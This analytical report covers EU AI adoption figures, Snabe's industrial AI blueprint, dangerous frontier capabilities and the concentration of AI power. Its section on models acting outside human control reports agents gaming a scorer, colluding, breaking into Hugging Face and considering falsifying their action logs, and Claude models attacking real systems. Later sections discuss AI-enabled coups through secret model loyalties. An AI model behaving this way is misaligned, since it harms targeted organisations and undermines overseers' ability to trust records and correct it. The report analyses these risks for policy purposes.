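The European Commission's main plan for spreading AI is its *Apply AI Strategy* (2025), published in October. The strategy covers ten industries and the public sector and has about €1 billion in funding. The Commission wants organisations to take an "AI first" approach, considering AI as a possible solution whenever they make important decisions. Six months earlier, in its *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), it had set out to make Europe a leader in both developing and using AI.

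According to the strategy, 13.5 percent of EU businesses used AI. In November 2026, Snabe put the figure at about one in five and von der Leyen put it at 37 percent. These figures differ mostly because of who collected them and what they counted, not because adoption nearly tripled in a year.

The two lower figures come from the same survey in different years, so the rapid rise between them is real. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, asks businesses with at least ten employees whether they use any of a list of AI technologies. It found that 13.5 percent did in 2024 and 20 percent did in 2025. Adoption varies widely between countries. In 2025, about 42 percent of Danish firms used AI, compared with about 5 percent of Romanian firms.

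Von der Leyen's figure probably comes from the European Investment Bank, whose 2025 survey found that 37 percent of EU firms used generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. The bank surveys a different sample of firms than Eurostat does and asks a broader question. A manager whose staff sometimes use ChatGPT might answer yes to the bank's question but find nothing that fits on Eurostat's list.

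| Figure | Who counted | What they counted |
|---|---|---|
| 13.5% | Eurostat, 2024 | EU firms with ten or more employees using at least one listed AI technology |
| 20% | Eurostat, 2025 | The same |
| 37% | European Investment Bank, 2025 | EU firms using generative AI |
| 38% | ECB, end of 2025 | Euro-area firms reporting at least moderate use |
| 7% | ECB, end of 2025 | Euro-area firms reporting significant use |

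In October, EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reported an even higher figure, this one for small and mid-sized companies. But its summary refers to companies "using AI and AM", so the figure may include a second technology. Lagarde also told Parliament that more than half of workers already use AI in their work. This is compatible with all the figures for firms, since employees can use a chatbot even if their employer hasn't adopted AI.

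The 7 percent is probably the most useful number for productivity. Fewer than one in five of the firms in the ECB's 38 percent use AI significantly. Most of the rest presumably use it as Snabe describes, to draft texts, help with marketing and handle office work. Smaller firms are also behind larger ones in every country Colajanni examined. They make up most of Europe's businesses, and Aldasoro and colleagues found that they had gained the least.

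### Snabe's blueprint

Snabe's document, *Europe's Industrial AI Opportunity – A Human-Centric Blueprint*, starts from how far behind Europe is in building AI. The United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, China 35, and Europe two, one from the EU and one from Britain, according to Adevărul's *Europa vrea să recupereze decalajul față de SUA și China*. These counts don't measure the models' quality, but Europe also received only 5 to 6 percent of the world's private investment in AI. By the end of 2026, two data-centre sites in the United States will together have more computing capacity for AI than all of Europe.

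Snabe proposes concentrating on industrial AI. According to Reuters' *EU envoy sounds alarm on Europe’s AI lag*, he said that "models and chips are not enough" in the physical world, where AI also needs engineering knowledge, industrial data and somewhere to be deployed. Europe has all three. His ten proposals cover six sectors and four layers of technology. The table draws on ABC Color, Adevărul and Key4biz's *AI industriale, presentato il piano di Snabe per l’Europa*.

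| Area | What Snabe wants by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Health | Care that prevents disease and suits the individual patient, with AI supporting doctors |
| Transport | 7% of Europeans using driverless vehicles |
| Advanced manufacturing | European industrial models and AI agents as standard in large engineering companies, with help for smaller ones |
| Farming and food | An AI "co-farmer" that can help run a whole farm |
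| Defence and space | "AI-native" armed forces in every member state and a stronger space industry |
| Robotics | Europe as the world's reference for building and testing intelligent robots |
| Models | Models for each sector, "world models" that simulate physical surroundings, and stronger European frontier models |
| Governance | Tools that let companies control their AI and change suppliers |
| Energy and compute | 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, up from less than 5%, running on clean power |
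| Semiconductors | A European centre for designing chips |

Some of these goals would be hard to check, because people could disagree in 2030 about, for example, whether an army is AI-native. The driverless vehicle target is clear but very ambitious, since 7 percent of the EU's population is about 31 million people. The compute target is harder than it looks, because the rest of the world will also be adding capacity. If world capacity triples by 2030, Europe's would have to grow at least ninefold to reach 15 percent.

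To make this possible, Snabe wants companies to share industrial data, the EU to simplify its rules, AI systems to be certified faster, and public money to go to projects that are too risky or slow for private investors. His data proposal is the most specific. Much of the data that could train an AI model for factories sits in separate databases owned by rival companies. Snabe wants standard contracts that settle who may use the data, who owns the resulting model and how the companies divide the benefits. He also wants firms to start retraining workers now, since about 80 percent of the people who will be working in 2030 already have jobs.

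Snabe believes Europe has 12 to 18 months to get going, according to B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026). Nobody could measure such a deadline precisely, but if he is right, the EU's timetable is a problem. His deadline falls between the end of November 2027 and the end of May 2028. The Commission is taking comments until 22 January 2027 and will decide on next steps in March. The farming proposal relies on money from the EU's next agricultural budget, which starts in 2028, when the deadline may already have passed. None of the recommendations is binding, so the Commission could drop any of them.

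Snabe chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which sells automation and software to factories and would benefit from a European push for industrial AI. The European Commission made him an unpaid adviser after checking for conflicts of interest, and he suspended his roles at Google Cloud and the AI company C3.ai. Mediafax's *Europa poate învinge SUA și China în cursa inteligenței artificiale industriale* reports that the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the appointment after complaints from campaign groups. Snabe's argument could still be right, but his commercial interest is a reason to look for support from people without one.

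### Can Europe gain most by using AI that others build?

The productivity research gives him some support. The IMF's model counts savings from using AI, wherever the developer is based, and Aldasoro and colleagues measured gains in firms that mostly didn't build the technology. A Danish pump manufacturer that halved its design time with an American AI model would keep most of the benefit, as long as the AI model was cheap.

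Snabe also has a good argument about data. Developers trained the big language models largely on publicly available text, but decades of measurements from turbines and production lines belong to the companies that recorded them. According to Mediafax, he told the Financial Times that specialised industrial models cost less and are worth more, and that the EU should invest in them instead of competing at any price with American and Chinese frontier models. This fits the medical evidence, since the AI that has helped patients so far was specialised.

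Draghi's figures raise a problem for the bet, however. If Europe kept pace with the United States outside the technology sector for twenty years and still fell behind, then much of the gap came from not owning the technology companies. Using AI well would make Europe richer, but it would not give Europe a technology company like Google. Monika Schnitzer, who chairs Germany's council of economic advisers, told an ECB forum in 2026 that Europe suffers from both too little innovation at the frontier and slow adoption, according to BTA's *Artificial Intelligence Will Test Europe's Ability to Boost Productivity*. She seems right, and a plan that fixes only adoption would not address the lack of frontier innovation.

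The bet also assumes that Europe is good at adopting technology, but so far it has been slow. A company selling an AI service across the EU faces internal barriers that Lagarde compares to a tariff of about 100 percent, while American firms can use the same models in a single large market.

General-purpose models might also erode the advantage of specialised data. GPT-6 can already design proteins, which until recently took specialised models. If a future model can work out how to run a production line from a manual and a few days of observation, decades of records will be worth less. This is far from certain, because factories have quirks that are in no manual, and a mistake there can injure someone. But Europe would be unwise to assume that its data will still be valuable by the time it agrees on how to share them.

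Europe's gains also depend on the price of AI. While several companies offer similar models, competition keeps most of the gains with users. If one or two companies pulled clearly ahead, they could charge European manufacturers nearly as much as the manufacturers gain from using the models. Much of the benefit could then go to the suppliers, even if all of Europe adopted AI.

### Losing access

Europe's reliance on AI for competitiveness would fail most clearly if it lost access to the models. Anthropic suspended two models in June 2026 after an order from the US government. The general-purpose model became available again some weeks later, but only organisations that the US government had approved could use the other, Bentzien (2026) reports in *EZB/Lagarde*. In October, China proposed export controls on the parameters that AI models learn in training, according to TRT Haber's *AB hızla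 sanayide yapay zekayı kullanmayı planlıyor*.

The June interruption caused no visible disruption to the financial system, which is unsurprising given the adoption figures. Only 7 percent of firms use AI significantly, and most of the others use it to write emails, so firms can manage without the best model for a few weeks. Specialised programs that run on a company's own computers would not have been affected.

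But if Europe succeeds in adopting AI, the next interruption would do much more damage. Formosa Deportiva's *Europe must build own AI or risk getting cut off* reports that Lagarde expects AI to be dispatching trains, watching patients on hospital wards and clearing payments between banks within a few years. The loss could then be larger than the 4 percent that AI had added, because companies that have reorganised around a model can't quickly return to their old methods, and some of the people who knew those methods will have left. A foreign government could also use the threat of a cutoff in a dispute over tariffs or digital taxes without carrying it out.

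Lagarde says Europe faces "an awkward choice" between holding back, which would give up the growth, and adopting AI quickly, which would make it dependent. She proposes that Europe have models that are "good enough" for most tasks and run in its own data centres. They could be weaker than the best American models, as long as losing access to those would be only an inconvenience.

Snabe's proposal to let companies change suppliers easily would protect a manufacturer from a provider that raises its prices or goes bankrupt. It would help much less if the US government ordered every American provider to cut off service at once, because the manufacturer would need an alternative the order didn't cover. Open-weight models could partly meet that need, since nobody can recall a copy the manufacturer is already running. They could keep drafting documents and checking parts, but a company whose product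 depended on the best model would still lose access to it.

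## Which AI capabilities are dangerous, and how strong is the evidence?

Supporters of restricting frontier AI mainly fear that models could attack computer systems, help someone make a biological weapon, or act outside human control. Models may also be speeding up their own development, which would leave less time to deal with the other dangers. The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks, because government testers have measured the skill directly and models have broken into real companies' systems. It is weakest for biological weapons, although one successful attack could kill far more people.

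### Cyber attack

An attacker usually has to find a flaw in a computer system, use it to get in, and then work through the network to something worth stealing or disabling. This takes skill and time, which limits how many attacks criminals can carry out. An AI model that does this work would let less skilled people carry out attacks and skilled people carry out more of them.

Testers measure this ability with capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden information. They also use cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. Some of the best public results come from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 for a limited group of users. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports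 that no model could complete an expert-level capture-the-flag task before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview succeeded at such tasks 73 percent of the time.

AISI's main cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. It could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates the systems that run industrial equipment. A month later, a newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

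AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete alone, measured by the time a person would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold increase in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Lyptus Research, a private research firm, tested models against ten security professionals and found a similar doubling time of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

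The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because no one was defending them and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access to the network. It couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

That summer, in tests that went wrong, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and Claude Mythos 5 reached a real security company's database. Nobody had weakened those systems for the tests, so frontier models can break into at least some real companies' systems.

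### Biological weapons

To use a pathogen as a weapon, someone would have to obtain it, grow it, keep it stable and spread it. Biologists spend years learning some of these skills. The main fear is that AI could make up for missing expertise. Researchers measure this as "uplift", the difference between how well people do with AI and with only the internet.

AI can greatly improve novices' performance on biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little biology experience on difficult questions from eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. They had up to 13 hours for some questions. Those who could use AI models were about four times as accurate as those who couldn't. Experts had also taken four of the sets without AI, and the novices with AI outscored them on three.

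AI models often did better alone than when novices used them. On a test of practical virology, leading experts averaged 22 percent, novices with AI scored 28 percent, and recent models working alone scored 55 to 61 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The novices evidently had trouble getting the models' best answers or recognising them.

AI gave novices little uplift in a laboratory trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly divided 153 novices into a group with frontier AI models that had no safety filters and a group with only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the novices worked alone on tasks that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without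 it.

Active Site, which ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could change the result. Results for smaller steps give a fuller picture. With AI, 68.8 percent of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may not have helped at all.

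The usual explanation is that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill that no text can teach, but bad advice from the models probably contributed too. SecureBio and RAND, two American research organisations, studied the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. A better model can stop recommending the wrong materials, even if it can't supply the manual skill. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn novices into virologists, but much weaker evidence about the models of December 2026.

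Newer evidence is limited. Before releasing its Beam model, the developer Reflection ran a small trial to test whether an early version helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, did. The trial involved no laboratory work, and its results weren't statistically significant (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Reflection has only begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

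Studies of novices may also test the wrong people, because trained biologists already have the hands-on skills that the novices lacked. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that experts are likely to gain speed, breadth and help with failed experiments rather than basic new abilities. Those gains could still matter a great deal to someone already close to succeeding. The review also cites tests in which AI agents beat the typical expert at designing DNA fragments and automating laboratory work.

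### The dual-use problem

A hospital can hire a security firm to test whether an intruder could reach its patient records. The firm's staff have to find a way in and work through the network as a criminal would, but stop before doing any damage. A model that can finish The Last Ones has much of the skill needed for such a test or a real attack. The difference is whether the hospital gave permission, and a model may have no reliable way to check that.

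In the laboratory trial, novices tried to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce an adeno-associated virus, a type that gene therapies use to carry healthy genes into patients' cells. A student who learned to do this could work on treatments for inherited diseases. The researchers chose the tasks because they also resemble the work of recreating a dangerous virus, although that would take further skills.

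This makes it difficult to remove only the harmful part of an ability. A developer could train a model to know nothing about producing viruses, but the model would then be less useful to a gene therapy laboratory. Specialised models have the same problem. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used specialised models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked. Such viruses might one day treat infections that resist antibiotics, but the ability to design a working virus is also a concern. A policy that restricted only general-purpose models would not cover this ability.

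Cyber defenders have one advantage because they can permanently repair a flaw if they find it first. In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the European Commission proposes to help European organisations use AI to find and repair flaws. It also expects criminals to gain frontier abilities over time as open models improve, so defenders may not have long. Defending against biological threats takes longer because a new vaccine must be developed, tested and manufactured before it protects anyone.

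### Models acting outside human control

A model can be dangerous without seeking power, because it may carry out an ordinary task by harmful means that nobody asked for, faster than people notice. Until 2026 most of the evidence came from artificial tests, but OpenAI and Anthropic have now disclosed cases in which their models harmed real organisations.

In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and accidentally gave some of them impossible tasks. It had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate on a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it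 into passing them.

The agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined anyway, partly to help the others. Together they did things that a similar agent probably couldn't have done alone. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' sample also showed interest in falsifying the record of their own actions. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' aim was to fool the scorer rather than people. However, people rely on the same records to supervise agents.

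The three investigators, two from the non-profit evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their account, but they said they had noted any important removals. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, later called the incident a "major warning shot" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence.

Anthropic found four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests that a partner company had built. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to get into the security company's database.

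At first Anthropic regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. It changed its mind after rerunning parts of the tests with clearer signs that the targets were real. Mythos 5 still attacked them and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the models had explained away inconvenient evidence and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It found no sign that they had goals beyond those tasks, tried to hide anything or tried to work with other agents.

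Newer models take harmful actions less often, but still do so frequently. In a recreation of one such test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two later models did so about 30 percent of the time. In a similar recreation, the later models acted only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated, so the results may not predict how they would treat real targets. These are also Anthropic's findings about its own products. It has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, and the EU's AI Office has asked both OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*.

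Von der Leyen told Parliament that agents had escaped their test environments. This describes the OpenAI case better than Anthropic's four, in which the environments were already open to the outside. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos described both companies' incidents mainly as failures of containment. He is right that proper isolation would probably have prevented the break-ins, but the lack of it explains only how the models reached real targets. It doesn't explain the more worrying fact that they continued once they had good reason to think the targets were real.

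The tests had asked the models to hack, and Anthropic had turned off the safeguards used in its public products. An assistant that drafts letters for a town hall is very unlikely to behave this way. The incidents are strong evidence that today's models can pursue a task recklessly and that developers may not find out until afterwards, but weak evidence that a model would turn against people for reasons of its own.

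### AI that speeds up its own development

Faster AI development could bring new medicines sooner and isn't harmful in itself. The danger is that models could gain abilities faster than testers can examine them and governments can respond. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human help.

The best evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. In November 2026 it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026). The models had made about two years of progress in one year on Anthropic's own index of test scores.

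METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty. It was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. People still direct the work and use the models mostly as assistants, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part, as The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

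Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures, estimating in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. In a study of software developers earlier in the year, METR (2026) warned that people's estimates of how much AI speeds them up can be quite unreliable. Even an accurate figure for one person wouldn't apply to the whole company, since a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

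There are good reasons to be cautious about METR's own estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved overall, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing it would have revealed trade secrets and shown competitors how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but without the evidence, outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

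METR saw no major obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident about this either. If the doubled pace continues, governments have much less time than their plans assume. The European Commission intends to support an EU centre in 2027 for testing AI models, including their cyber abilities. At that pace, the models it has to test could advance as much during 2027 as they once would have in two years.

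### Do the tests overstate the danger?

Sceptics point out that an attacker needs equipment, money, patience and a motive as well as skill. This argument is strongest in biology. As Olvera explains in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, making a bioweapon requires many difficult steps to succeed in sequence. If each of seven steps has a 50 percent chance of working, the chance that they all work is less than 1 percent. Olvera thinks AI helps substantially with planning but not with most of the physical work.

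By the same arithmetic, a modest improvement at each step could matter. If AI raised the chance of success at each of the seven steps from 50 to 70 percent, the chance of completing all of them would rise to about 8 percent, roughly ten times as high. The increase at each step matches the 1.4-fold improvement that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task. But their estimate was very uncertain, and novices with AI were no more likely to complete the core tasks than those without it, so nobody knows whether the gains multiply in this way.

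Biological attacks are rare partly because few people want to commit them and those who do seldom have the expertise, as Transformer explains in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Amodei replies that AI could give that expertise to anyone with the motive, and that one successful attack could kill millions. There is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*. But the rarity of past attacks is a poor guide to future risk if it was mainly due to a lack of skill.

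In cybersecurity, sceptics argue that ordinary defences still work. McKerchar of Sophos, which sells security, argues that long-established practices still determine who gets hacked, and AISI similarly advises installing updates and controlling access. The advice is sound, but many organisations don't follow it. A criminal with a capable model can try thousands of organisations, loses little from each failure, and needs only a few to have left a flaw unrepaired. A failed biological experiment, by contrast, can waste weeks of work and scarce materials.

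The obstacles outside the model therefore protect people much better from biological weapons than from cyber attacks, at least for now. A laboratory trial with current models would show whether they still protect people this well from biological weapons. The 2025 trial took eight weeks, so a government could have an answer within months.

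## Why does it matter if only a few companies or states hold the strongest AI?

The danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons is a reason to let fewer people use the strongest models. But those who keep the models then have an advantage over everyone else. They could use it to overcharge customers, put pressure on other countries or, in the worst case, take over a government. They could also hide their best models, so that no public authority knew what the models could do. How serious these risks are depends largely on how far ahead the leaders are and how long they stay ahead.

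### Who holds frontier AI now

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that ranks models on an index of their abilities. Chinese models have trailed by 7 months on average, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months.

Compute is concentrated too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute of five leading developers, all American-owned, in units of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

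| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (millions of H100 equivalents) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware and rent most of it from cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The five developers in the table probably used less than half of the world total, so a newcomer could still find compute to rent. But Epoch AI expects that the top developers may take a much larger share within a few years.

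About 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Chinese figure is uncertain because smuggled chips may make up about a third of China's compute, and economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their own data on China as a minimum.

Europe's major reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than a single Amazon and Anthropic site in Indiana, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe's capacity at about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts a year earlier.

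Rankings of public models leave out the models that companies use only internally. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more capable than their public ones, according to NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'*. One of them was the version of Claude behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. The leading companies are therefore probably further ahead than the rankings show, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

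### Market power over firms

Training a frontier model is very expensive, but serving one more customer costs little. A company with many customers can therefore spread the training cost more widely and spend more on its next model, which wins it more customers. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra described fierce competition among developers, but warned that these economies of scale could eventually allow one or a few of them to dominate the market.

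They also worried about companies that operate at several levels of the industry. A cloud company that sells its own models has a reason to give rival model developers worse terms, and a model developer that sells its own applications has a reason to do the same to customers who build competing ones. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority raised similar concerns in 2024, when it counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same few technology companies. The ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, likewise found in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that one or a few firms dominate critical points in the supply chain.

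If a company in Lyon uses an American model to draft discharge letters for hospitals, the model's developer could raise its price. It could also start selling the same service itself, using a better model that it offers to nobody else. Internal deployment, where a developer uses a model within its own business, makes this second possibility more serious, because a developer with a very capable model may earn more by competing with its customers than by serving them.

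For this to happen, the company must have no good alternative, switching must be expensive, and the developer's lead must last. The current evidence is mostly against the first condition. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that, on cybersecurity tasks both models always solved, an older Claude model cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28. A developer can't charge much extra when a rival's model does the same work for far less.

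Customers still seem willing to pay for the best models, or at least for American ones. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Some of the gap may reflect distrust of Chinese suppliers rather than the quality of their models. But a European company that rules out Chinese models for security reasons has fewer alternatives than the price comparison suggests.

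### Leverage over states

A government can turn its AI companies' market position into political power by threatening to cut off another country's access to their models. The threat works only if the government has legal authority over the companies and the other country relies on them and has no substitutes outside that government's control. The order that made Anthropic suspend two models in June 2026 showed that the US government has this authority, although it cited national security and demanded nothing from Europe. Competition between American companies protects a German manufacturer from being overcharged but not from a cutoff, because one government can give orders to all of them.

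Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026) treats compute as a source of leverage, since a continent with little of its own must run its AI on someone else's machines. Data centres in Europe would only partly reduce this dependence. If an American developer withdrew its model's weights, even a well-equipped data centre in Portugal might have no equally good model to run.

Europe could retaliate against a cutoff, which makes the threat of one less credible. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and American developers would lose European customers. But a chipmaker that stops receiving new machines can keep using its old ones for years, whereas a hospital would notice within hours if it lost access to a model. The threat therefore gives limited leverage over Europe today, but that leverage will grow as European organisations depend more on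 frontier AI.

### Taking power without people

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought made the most detailed case for a graver danger, that someone could use AI to seize a country. They start from the fact that a would-be dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to help. In Moscow in August 1991, for example, a coup failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would no longer need their consent.

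Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of government could replace staff and soldiers with AI systems that openly obey only the leader. The head of an AI company, or someone else with access to training, could build secret loyalties into models that the army and ministries then adopt. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to AI that is better than any human at designing weapons, planning, persuading people and hacking, and use it to gain power until nobody could stop them.

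The argument needs several strong assumptions:

- AI must be able to replace most of the people whose cooperation a coup needs, including those who use force.
- Armies and governments must give it that work.
- A few people must be able to direct the AI without others noticing or overruling them.
- The AI must obey.
- Opponents must not have comparable AI of their own.

The first assumption is false today because no army can function without soldiers. The second is becoming more plausible, and Snabe's blueprint calls for "AI-native" armed forces in every EU member state by 2030. Those forces could still include soldiers, but every job that passes from a person to a machine removes someone who could refuse an illegal order.

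The Hugging Face incident gives reason to doubt that a well-trained model would refuse too, since OpenAI's agents described the attack as unethical in their reasoning and joined in anyway. The same unreliability would be a problem for a usurper, whose success would depend on systems that might not follow orders. But if developers learn to make models perfectly obedient without settling whom the models should obey, they will also have solved that problem for the usurper.

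Company leaders have to deal with employees, shareholders and courts, and a company with no army can't hold a country. The likelier danger is that a head of government who already commands the police and armed forces uses AI to seize total power, perhaps with a developer's help. Nobody can put a reliable probability on this, but a successful coup could be very hard to reverse. Strikes and mutinies have brought down other regimes, but they work only when the regime needs the people taking part, and AI could replace them.

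### Models that governments can't see

Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, examined the risks of internal deployment in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). A developer has its strongest model before anyone else does, and one of the model's most valuable uses is research on the next model, which will be even better at that research. A company that expects these gains to compound, and the winner to take nearly everything, has good reason to keep the model to itself. Selling access would help rivals, who could study the model or train their own on its answers.

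If only a few companies or states hold the strongest AI, governments may no longer know what it can do. In the past, a company or country that was gaining power quickly usually had to hire people, build factories or raise an army, which outsiders could see. A company whose researchers are mostly AI could gain a great deal of power without hiring anyone. Outsiders could see its data centres, but they couldn't tell from looking whether the computers were being used to answer customers' questions or to design a new model.

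Many safety tests take place shortly before a model's public release, so they come late for a model already in use inside the company and may never happen for one that stays there. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that such a model can do harm if a foreign state steals it, employees misuse it, or it acts in ways its developer didn't intend. An Anthropic spokesperson similarly told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

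This harm depends on fewer assumptions than a coup does. The company needs only a model well ahead of its public ones, a reason to keep quiet, and no effective duty to tell the authorities. The first two conditions already seem to hold. Companies do disclose some information, as when Anthropic let METR examine its internal data, but Anthropic chose to allow that study and kept much of the evidence from the public.

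The practical problem for a European government is delay. If officials learn about a new hacking ability only when a model goes on sale, they may find out six months after the company did. Until hospitals are told about the ability, they can't repair their systems against it.

### Will competitors catch up?

One response to these concerns is that no lead lasts. Open-weight models have repeatedly caught up with leading models. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, calculates that open models took more than a year to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they did in July 2024, and about seven months to match GPT-4o, which they did by that December. Epoch AI puts the average lag in the first months of 2026 at four months. Followers can learn from published research and from the leaders' products, which is cheaper than discovering everything themselves.

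Results for cybersecurity are similar, though less clear. AISI found in July that open-weight models trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at 6 to 7 months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, concluded that GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model, was still significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. These findings are compatible because, when progress is fast, a model can be only a few months behind and still be much weaker.

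The main weakness of the objection is that it counts the lag in months, which can make followers seem to be keeping up even as the gap in ability grows. If models are improving twice as fast as before, as METR estimated for Anthropic's, a six-month lead now represents as much progress as a one-year lead used to.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, adds that a single figure doesn't show which abilities the followers have matched. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026), he expects open models to keep trying to catch up indefinitely. The comparisons also cover only released models. If a developer keeps its best model to itself for six months, a rival that is four months behind the public frontier may be ten months behind that developer, and it can't train on the unreleased model's answers.

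Limited access to hardware may make catching up harder. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1 percent by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips. Chinese developers have stayed close despite having far less compute, so the gap may hold them back less than one would expect from these figures. The gap would matter more if progress came to depend on running huge numbers of AI systems as researchers at once.

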